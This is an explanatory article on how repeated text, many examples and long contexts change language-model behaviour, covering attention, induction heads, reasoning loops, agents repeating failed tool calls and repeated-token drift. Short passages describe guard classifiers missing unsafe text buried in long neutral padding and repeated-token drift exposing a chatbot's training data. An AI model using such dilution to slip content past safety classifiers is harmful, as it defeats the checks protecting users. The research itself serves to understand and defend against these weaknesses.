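# How repeated text and many examples in the context change what language models do

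## How a language model processes its context

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Its context is all the text it has before it when it makes a prediction: the developer's instructions, any documents, the user's question, and whatever the model has written so far. A different context gives a different output, although the model's parameters (the numbers that training has set) stay the same. Mostly this is what people want, since it is how a model comes to answer the question someone actually asked. But the output also shifts with features of the context that have little to do with its meaning, such as how often a sentence occurs, how many worked examples come before the question, or how many thousands of words of unrelated material sit in between. These shifts affect the accuracy of ordinary answers. They also bear on safety, because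 many of the classifiers that screen text for harmful content are language models too. (Training data can repeat itself as well, but that changes the parameters and is a different subject.)

### Tokens, probabilities and nats

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The paper used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words take several. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel as a test text. In that paragraph, "The Dursleys" is four tokens, the last of which is "leys".

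At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. To produce text, a program uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Any phrase the model produces therefore becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

The probability of a longer string comes from multiplying, as the *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) set out. For three tokens:

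P(x₁ x₂ x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁ x₂)

If the three factors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the string has probability 0.09. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes very small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11 nats, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean higher probabilities. An increase of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7, for example from 10% to 27%.

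Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines in the usual way as the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next. Many measurements of repetition compare the loss on the same sentence in two contexts and report the difference in nats.

### Attention, step by step

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a second step that processes each position separately, so only attention lets one position in the context affect what the model computes at another. Any effect of repetition, examples or length therefore depends on attention.

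An attention head is a unit that carries out the attention step. It computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query and a key, which are used for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. For a given position, the head then does the following.

1. It compares that position's query with the key of each available token by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by a constant (the square root of the vectors' length) gives the score.
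2. It applies softmax, the function that turns raw scores into positive weights summing to 1. The weight of a token with score s is eˢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all the available tokens.
3. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds them up. The output is this weighted average.

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The tokens' values are actually vectors, but if they were the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2, which is close to the highest-scoring token's value but raised a little by the other two.

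Because the weights must sum to 1, a head has to assign all of its weight even when nothing in the context is relevant, and many heads then put much of it on the first token, whatever that token is (an attention sink). Every added token also takes weight from the rest. In the example, a fourth token with score 0 would lower the top weight from 0.67 to 0.61. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that under softmax this loss occurs however low the new token's score is. The fall in weight on the relevant tokens is called attention dilution.

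A language model runs many attention heads in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 in each of its 96 layers. Each head learns its own way of computing queries, keys and values, so different heads perform different functions. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

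The scores as described don't depend on word order, so the original transformer adds to each token's vector a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position. Two copies of the same word enter the first layer as vectors that differ only in that pattern.

### The causal mask

In language models that write text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented this restriction, called a causal mask, by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The mask is needed because the model predicts every token of a training text in one pass, and without it each position would have access to the token it was supposed to predict.

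The order of the input matters because a token cannot attend to the tokens after it. When a long document comes before the question about it, the model computes all the document's vectors without access to the question. When the question comes first, the document's tokens can attend to it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, note that the two orders often give different accuracy for this reason. Only the final token can attend to the entire input, and the model uses that token's vector to predict the token that follows.

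### Learning from examples in the context

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, made in-context learning widely known. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its context, with no change to its parameters. For example, a prompt in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye". A capable model continues with the French word for "goodbye", even though the prompt doesn't mention French or translation. Each completed pair is called a shot. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no shots, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

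The context window, the maximum length of the context, limits how many examples a prompt can hold. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, which fit 10 to 100 examples in most tasks. By 2025, windows of more than 100,000 tokens were common, which made prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples practical.

Whether "learning" is the right word has not been settled. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the shots or recognises one it met in training. Lampinen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models still performed accurately when the shots had random answers. For those tasks, recognition looks like the better explanation, because the answers gave the model nothing correct to learn from.

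Lampinen and colleagues also argue for using the term much more broadly, to cover any case where context, including instructions and role descriptions, lowers the loss on later tokens. Olsson and colleagues measure an effect of this broader kind by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the gap was under 0.15 nats. It then jumped within a narrow window to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, across models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

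### Four ways to change a context

People often speak of "repetition" or "long prompts" when they could mean any of four things.

- The same string repeated. "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat on the mat. The cat" makes "sat" a very likely next token.
- The same claim or question repeated, perhaps in other words. A user asks "Are you sure?" and then, two messages later, "Is that really right?"
- Many different examples of one behaviour. Two hundred English words, no two alike, each come with a French translation.
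- Sheer length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave a model a two-line algebra problem with the answer 146, then put 25,000 spaces between the problem and the question, and the model replied that the value could not be determined.

These categories overlap, which makes experiments hard to interpret. A prompt with two hundred translations is also long, and it repeats its layout two hundred times. A claim repeated word for word is also a repeated string, and researchers distinguish the two mostly by what they measure: whether the model copies the words or whether it judges the claim differently. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) measured judgement in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*. They showed four models a series of simulated social media feeds in which one post recurred, then asked for ratings. Gemma-3-4b-it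 rated the recurring claims as truer than new ones, while GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. So even within one category, the effect can depend on the model.

Effects from different categories can push in opposite directions, and the softmax arithmetic gives a rough idea why. In the earlier example with scores 2, 1 and 0, the token with score 1 holds 0.24 of the weight. If we add two copies of that token, the three together hold 0.49. If we instead add two filler tokens with score 0, the share of the score-1 token falls to 0.21. The example is simplified, since real copies sit at different positions and their scores drift apart from layer to layer, but it shows that added length and added repetition can have different effects.

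Leviathan and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison on real models. They gave seven commercial models each prompt twice in a row, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. At a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.1, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. The gain disappeared when they instead padded the prompts with full stops to the same length as the doubled version, so it came from something about the repeated content and not from the extra length alone.

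Du and colleagues found that longer input often lowers accuracy. When they inserted unrelated essays to lengthen multiple-choice problems to about 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems without error, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Diluted attention can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when they masked the filler so the model couldn't attend to it. The size of the loss varies widely. With spaces as the filler, GPT-4o lost no accuracy on a simple addition task, and Gemini did slightly better at school mathematics.

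### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is any system that labels text, typically a user's prompt or a model's reply, as safe or unsafe. Many are language models because a developer can train an existing model further on labelled examples and have it predict the verdict as a token, as *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes. For example, Llama Guard 3 is a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and WildGuard is a version of Mistral-7B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

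A guard model of this kind has the same causal mask and softmax as the model it came from, but it may share only some of that model's responses to repetition and length. It can still be subject to dilution, which needs only a long input. It is probably less prone to self-reinforcing copying, which builds up over a long output, because many guard models produce little more than a verdict. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) offers some early evidence that the distinction between length and repetition matters for guard models too. The share of unsafe passages they caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1% as neutral text around the passage grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% when copies of the passage filled the space.

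*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters in which each token attends to the tokens both before and after it, so effects that depend on the causal mask have no obvious way to arise in it.

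## Why repeated text makes the model repeat it again

A language model sometimes repeats a sentence until it reaches its length limit. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. Prompted with a passage about a lunar crater, a model wrote one new sentence and then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. People rarely do this. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles the model was trained on, the rate of back-to-back sentence repetition is about 0.02%, so the model was not simply imitating its training text.

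Whether a loop appears depends partly on how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before softmax converts them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top few tokens and a high one spreads it out. Loops are most common at low temperatures, including temperature 0, which means greedy decoding.

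### From one copy to a loop

The best-studied cause is the induction head, which copies from earlier in the context. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) traces the concept to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021. An induction head needs help from an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains why with the string A B C A B. When the model reaches the second B, the token that would continue the pattern is C.

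1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at C now carries a trace of the B before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the query of the second B with the keys of earlier positions. The trace of B makes C a good match, so C gets a high attention weight.
3. The head's output raises the score of C as the next token.
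4. If the program picks C, it appends C to the context, which now holds the string "A B C" twice. The next time "A B" comes up, there are two places to copy from.

The last step turns copying into a loop. A toy calculation shows why extra copies should strengthen it. Suppose a context contains 20 unrelated tokens plus some copies of a five-token sentence. In each copy, one token matches the induction head's query and has score 2, and every other token has score 0. With one copy, the matching token gets 0.24 of the attention weight. With two copies, the matching tokens together get 0.35, and with ten they get 0.55. Since every copy also adds four tokens that don't match, the share can never exceed 0.65. Real heads are messier, but we should expect roughly the same fast rise and leveling off.

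The evidence that induction heads do the copying is strongest in small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, disabling them in models made only of attention layers damages in-context learning, and the heads emerge abruptly in training just when in-context learning improves (the jump to 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues measured). The evidence is less clear in larger models. Doan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads one after another and copying ability fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute a little.

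### Measuring self-reinforcement

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a model with 750 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They took a sentence, repeated it 100 times, and recorded the probability of each of its tokens in each copy. For a sentence of L tokens, they tracked the average:

TPₙ = (1/L) × Σ P(xₗ | n earlier copies of the sentence, then x₁ … xₗ₋₁), summed over l = 1 to L

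TPₙ is the average token probability of a sentence when it has already appeared n times in the context, and self-reinforcement is the rise of TPₙ as n grows. For the word "oranges" in the sentence "I love oranges.", we can compare P(oranges | I love) with P(oranges | I love oranges. I love).

The experiment used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies, the average probability rose almost monotonically and then leveled off. More copies also increased the share of tokens that had both risen in probability and become the most probable choice, which are the tokens greedy decoding would write.

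Repetition raised a sentence's probability more when the sentence was likely to begin with. The probabilities of the Wikipedia and book sentences rose faster than those of the random strings and ended higher. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces likely text, which the model is especially prone to get stuck repeating. This also suggests that random sampling helps because sampled sentences start out less likely, so repetition reinforces them less, and because a chance pick can break the pattern.

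Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in larger models. When they repeated "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats raised the average sentence probability in all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 125 million to 65 billion parameters.

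Xu and colleagues saw only weak reinforcement of random strings, while Yan and colleagues saw the probability of such strings climb from near zero to near one. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to bigger models and far more training data, which seems plausible. If so, a low starting probability protects less against repetition in a large model than the 2022 results implied.

Partial repetition also makes a model more likely to repeat text. Yan and colleagues kept between one and four tokens of a random sentence fixed and replaced the others with new random tokens each time. For example, "Apple there is red" is followed by "Apple logo is red" and "Apple juice is red". Even a single fixed token produced some reinforcement. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability of the second following the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated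 the two, the probability rose to about 0.2, almost regardless of the distance between them. Larger models showed more of this reinforcement.

The way words repeat in ordinary text can explain why training produces this habit. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. For example, the word "crater" recurs throughout an article about craters. A model that raises the probability of words it has already seen is therefore predicting its training text correctly. But it also extends the pattern to whole sentences, where the pattern doesn't hold in human text.

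Self-reinforcement is also useful. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B worked multiple-choice questions, then blanked out the text of the questions and options, keeping only the repeated layout ("A.", "B.", "Answer:") and the final letters. The model still put its probability on the letters A to D. This ability dropped sharply when they replaced the layout words with equivalents. Removing self-reinforcement altogether would therefore probably weaken the model's ability to follow a format from examples.

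### The components behind loops

More recent work has looked for the parts of the model that cause repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways models waste computation, describes "repetition neurons" in the step of each layer that processes positions separately. The survey cites causal analysis by Doan and colleagues, in which these neurons often sit downstream of induction heads and amplify their copying signal. It also covers a theory of "induction head toxicity" by Wang and colleagues (2025), which proposes that loops occur when induction heads contribute so much to the final scores that they outweigh the other heads.

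Interventions give better evidence than correlations about what causes repetition. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into many separate features, to find features connected with repetition. Switching these features on caused repetition, and switching them off reduced it. The experiments covered three models, GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so we don't yet know whether the result holds for the largest models. The choice of features also depended on a cutoff that the researchers based on human judgements of what counts as repetitive.

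Copying may not be the only cause of loops, as the title of *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) suggests. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* distinguishes the copying circuit, which develops late in training and makes predictions with high confidence, from a second mechanism that appears very early in training and has no dedicated circuit. In the second, attention concentrates on tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the model defaults to repeating itself even when nothing in the prompt repeats. If that is right, turning down induction heads would not stop all loops.

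### Reasoning models that loop

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

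All nine models looped at low temperature. Some had been distilled, which means that a small "student" was trained on text that a larger "teacher" wrote. Among the models that DeepSeek distilled into Qwen, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and the one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, and its teacher QwQ-32B in only 4%. At temperature 0, the same OpenThinker model looped in 51% of its responses to harder problems and 13% of its responses to easier ones.

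The gap between student and teacher is the most informative of these numbers, because a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore blame errors in learning and propose two ways such errors lead to loops.

One proposed cause of repetition is called risk aversion. Suppose a student model learns from a teacher that, at some point in a proof, takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. Restating is easy to learn, but the correct step is hard, and the student can't tell it apart from four wrong alternatives. Training then leads the student to spread the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each a probability of 0.14. Restating still has a probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it, and does so again whenever the proof returns to the same point. In general,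 the student gets stuck whenever p > (1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of the easy action and n is the number of steps the student can't distinguish.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on random walks through star-shaped graphs. The walk had to find the right branch out of five and could always return to the start. Under greedy decoding, the model moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It found the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% that guessing would achieve.

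The other proposal is that a transformer's small errors persist. In a version of the task where all five branches were equally good guesses, the model should have given each a probability of 0.2. Instead, it gave slightly more to one or two of them, and to the same ones at each visit. Its top choice stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits, which copying could explain, since the earlier choice was already in the context. But its second choice also stayed the same in 60% of cases, and greedy decoding never writes the second choice, so self-reinforcement can't be the only cause.

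Where does self-reinforcement come in? Pipis and colleagues describe it as a catalyst. At the start of a loop the probabilities look fairly normal, and they become more and more extreme as the text repeats. In the graph task, adding looping walks at a rate of one per thousand training examples was enough to produce this build-up. With those examples, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without them, it stayed roughly constant. (The group later found an error in how it had padded the training data for the graph experiments and retrained the models. These are the corrected results, and the tests on the nine open models were unaffected.)

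*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from attention weights. In the models studied, most of the weight goes to the first tokens of the context (attention sinks) and the most recent 128 tokens. This is normally harmless, but once the recent text consists of repeats, they get a growing share of the weight, and the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero.

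They also built a benchmark of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, made up of long high-precision arithmetic and recursive logic puzzles. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model looped on 62% of them. The large commercial models looped much less often, with Claude Opus 4.1 looping on 4.7% to 6.7% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% to 7.4%, depending on whether extended reasoning was on. Nearly all of these loops repeated digits rather than sentences, and neither model looped on two ordinary test sets. These models are from 2025 and have since had successors. The comparison with the open models is rough because the commercial ones ran with their default decoding settings.

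Duan and colleagues report no significant link between model size and looping, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In Duan's results, however, the distilled Qwen models loop less as they get larger (62%, 56% and 50% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), while the Qwen3 models stay near 30% at every size. Size probably helps when it reduces errors in learning, and training matters at least as much.

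Before a model starts repeating sentences word for word, it repeats the same reasoning in different words, with many sentences that open with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activations that caught 64% to 76% of these loops in advance, typically about 40 sentences early. It also flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses, too many for automatic use. For example, if 50 of 1,000 responses were going to loop, a detector that catches 76% of loops and wrongly flags 28% of normal responses would stop 38 loops and 266 normal responses.

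### When the repeated text is a failed tool call

In all these cases the text gives no sign that the repetition is a mistake, but an agent's context can include one. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a calendar or a program interpreter. The software around the model (the harness) keeps a transcript, and when a call fails, it usually appends the failed call and the error message so that the model can correct itself. But this also puts the failed call in the context, where the model can copy it.

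Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which influence wins. This is a single-author preprint from August 2026 on very small models: six of them, from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The central quantity is the corrective gain. For a context C and a failed call a:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, error message)

An error message should make the failed call less likely, which would make G positive. Gumaan took correct calls in a simulated office with twelve tools, broke each one in a fixed way (a missing argument, a misspelt tool name), and compared the probability of the broken call before and after the transcript recorded its failure. G was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats over the whole call. This is about −1.03 nats per token, which means that the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8. In every model,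 G was negative for at least 90% of the test items.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, the models would have repeated the failed call token for token in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt. The three SmolLM2 models accounted for almost all of these repeats, with rates of 43%, 41% and 27%. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a rate of 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B had no repeats, even though the failed call had become more likely in them too.

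To find the cause, Gumaan used a third version of the transcript, in which a neutral message simply acknowledges the call. This splits the effect into two parts:

−G = copying term + meaning term

copying term = log P(a | C, a, neutral message) − log P(a | C)

meaning term = log P(a | C, a, error message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral message)

The copying term measures the effect of having the call in the context, and the meaning term measures what the error message adds. If the models understood and used the error message, the meaning term would be strongly negative. On the tool calls, copying accounted for 83% of the harm. The meaning term accounted for the rest and was slightly positive, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it names the tool and the argument again.

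In a second test, on repairing short Python programs with real interpreter output, three of the models again showed a gain close to −1 nat per token. Here the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error message had an effect in the right direction, but it was far too weak to matter.

Copying also raises the probability of the correct call, by 4.30 nats on average, because it usually differs from the failed call in a single detail. But the failed call gains much more, so the correct call ends up about 13 nats further behind. Gumaan also ran a control in which the transcript recorded the failure of a different wrong call. The original failed call was then 13.7 nats less likely than under the standard transcript, so most of the effect depends on the transcript containing that exact call.

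Several smaller variations fit the same explanation. Making the error message longer and more helpful had no measurable effect. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python does with the offending line, made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely. A second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats, so the repetition reinforced itself even though the model was explicitly corrected each time.

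### Four remedies for repeated calls

If copying is the problem, the fix has to address the text being copied. Gumaan compared four options. The harness can describe the failure instead of quoting it, such as by saying that a call to create an event failed because an argument had the wrong format. It can ban the exact string at the decoder, the part of the program that picks tokens. It can add an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Or it can delete the failed attempt from the transcript and let the model try again.

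In the probability measurements, replacing the failed call with a description removed 76% of the effect. The call was still about 4 nats more likely than before the attempt, but greedy decoding almost never reproduced it. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit comes from leaving out the call, not from the wording of the description. The instruction not to repeat the call changed its log-probability by +0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that a model doesn't reliably suppress a string in its context even when an instruction forbids it.

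Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks with up to six steps each, under greedy decoding.

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the call and the error (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Quotes both and adds an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
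| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Quotes both and bans the string at the decoder | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Describes the failure and bans the string | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to by far the most repetition, because it restores the exact context that produced the failed call, and greedy decoding gives the same output in the same context. Random sampling would add some variation, so the effect should be weaker in agents that run at higher temperatures. Gumaan cites work by Yang (2026) that recommends deleting the attempt, because coding agents make more errors on a retry when the earlier attempt is still in the context. The two findings are compatible, since deleting the attempt can help if something else about the retry is different.

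The ban is the most reliable way to stop exact repeats. It must block only the last token of the forbidden string, because blocking the first would also rule out the corrected call, which typically begins the same way. The model may still write a slight variant. In one run, it kept its faulty call and began adding pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

None of the remedies that act on the string helped the model solve more tasks, but the instruction helped it solve four more of the 24. Repetition also fell with the instruction, though the drop was small enough to be noise. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and with so few tasks I would not draw strong conclusions from this result.

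## What happens when a single token is repeated many times

When writing one word over and over, some language models eventually drift into unrelated text, a failure called repeated-token divergence. This is surprising because self-reinforcement makes a repeated text more likely with each copy, which should make the task easy. Such drift once exposed passages of a deployed chatbot's training data. Models also often give the wrong number when asked how many copies of a token their input contains. Both failures can arise because attention takes an average, and an average over identical tokens hardly changes as their number grows.

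### How the first token becomes an attention sink

The explanation of the drift starts with attention sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured them by averaging the weight each head puts on the first token and counting the heads where this average exceeds 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads passed that threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token gets high attention scores because its key lines up closely with the queries of later tokens. Its value vector is small, so this attention adds little to the output.

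Researchers still disagree about whether sinks only absorb spare attention weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a competing view, in which a sink holds information for the model to retrieve later.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model singles out the first token, which LLaMA-2-7B does in two stages.

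1. In the first layer, attention heads give low scores to the current token and higher scores to any other token. The causal mask leaves the first token with only itself to attend to, so its output is its own value, unmixed with anything else. This output differs so clearly from the outputs at later positions that a single neuron separates the two groups perfectly.
2. In the second layer, two "sink neurons" respond to this mark and add very large numbers to the first token's vector. In the layers that follow, the enlarged vector attracts attention.

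*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) fits this account. In the same model, attention on the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, at the same point as the size of that token's vector.

### Why a long run resembles a first token

Suppose a prompt has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one token. At the last copy, an attention head's output is a weighted average of k different values and n identical ones. As n grows, the ordinary tokens' share of the weight shrinks towards zero, and the output approaches the repeated token's value. The head would produce the same output if that token were alone at the start of a text.

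Yona and colleagues prove that in a one-layer model the gap between the two attention outputs is at most

2 × r × k × e^δ / n

Here r is the size of the largest value vector, and δ is a constant that depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit, and doubling the number of ordinary tokens doubles it. The proof extends to any number of layers by induction. With enough copies, the model's predictions therefore approach its predictions for that word alone. Almost anything can follow a single word, which would explain why the continuation has little to do with the request.

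In practice, the sink neurons respond to long runs of a repeated token. Yona and colleagues found that the repeated tokens' vectors grew with the number of copies until they were about as large as the first token's vector. Setting the sink neurons to zero shrank both the repeated tokens' vectors and the first token's. A sink appeared after about 450 copies in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

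Gu and colleagues found that when the input was one token repeated throughout, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to 0% in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their measure counts only the weight on the first token, but with this input every copy has the same enlarged vector, so the copies divide the weight among themselves. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also found nearly identical vectors for repeated tokens in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM.

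Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as the first token must. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Forcing this in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect. Changing the position number attached to the first token's key barely weakened that token's sink.

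They then used inputs of 64 tokens, all identical or with one different token near the start. In Llama-3.2-3B, identical tokens all developed enlarged vectors, but a single different token prevented this at the positions after it. Two other models behaved the same way, while in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B the effect was weaker and depended on which tokens were used. Yona and colleagues did get enlarged vectors after a prefix of ordinary text, but they repeated the token hundreds or thousands of times. The two results are probably consistent, because one different token still holds a noticeable share of the weight in a short input.

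The evidence for the sinks is stronger than the evidence for the drift. The neuron experiment measured the size of vectors, and the only evidence that the drift stops when the sinks disappear is a few sample outputs. Some tokens never formed sinks in LLaMA-2, however often they were repeated. Yona and colleagues found the first-layer behaviour described above only in LLaMA-2, so other models must mark the first token in some other way.

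### Repairing the drift

In LLaMA-2, different heads mark different groups of tokens, and a sequence of different tokens from the same group can also produce a sink. The simplest defence, a filter that rejects long runs of one token, would miss these sequences. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often they change a model's output.

Their patch changes the sink neuron instead. It records the neuron's value at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and copies that value to every later position, including those of new tokens the model writes. The first token keeps its sink, which models need to write fluent text.

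Yona and colleagues checked the side effects on five standard tests. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its other scores changed by less than 0.3. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each test. They call these changes negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA-2, but Mistral's drop on every test suggests a small real loss in performance.

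Newer designs may remove the cause of this drift. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a gate on the attention output that lets a head contribute nothing, so the head no longer needs a sink. A model without sinks should not drift for the reason given here. It could still miscount the repeated tokens, because attention still averages over them.

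### Why attention loses count

Take a context that consists only of n identical tokens, each with value v. If their scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/n, and the output is

n × (1/n) × v = v

The result is the same for 10 copies and for 10,000.

A different token at the front gives the model something to measure the run against. Let c be the ratio of its exponentiated score to that of one token in the run. The total weight on the run is then

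w(n) = n / (c + n)

and one more copy adds

w(n + 1) − w(n) = c / ((c + n)(c + n + 1)) ≈ c / (c + n)²

A first token that acts as a sink has a large c. The numbers below are for c = 100, which means the first token's score is 4.6 higher than that of each token in the run.

| Copies (n) | Weight on the run | Added by one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.00008 |
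| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.000001 |

With exact arithmetic, we could recover the count n from the weight w, since n = cw/(1 − w). But models usually run at low precision. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.004. At 1,000 copies, moving the weight by one step takes about 50 more copies.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transformers need glasses!*. They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Once the difference is smaller than the rounding error, the model has to give the same answer for both, so if it is asked to count the tokens, at least one answer is wrong. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference for a string of ones came close to the rounding limit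 at about 50 digits. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

### How much position information helps

Without a causal mask or any position information, attention preserves only the ratios between token counts. As Barbero and colleagues point out, "10" and "1100" would then get the same representation. How much position information helps depends on where the model adds it.

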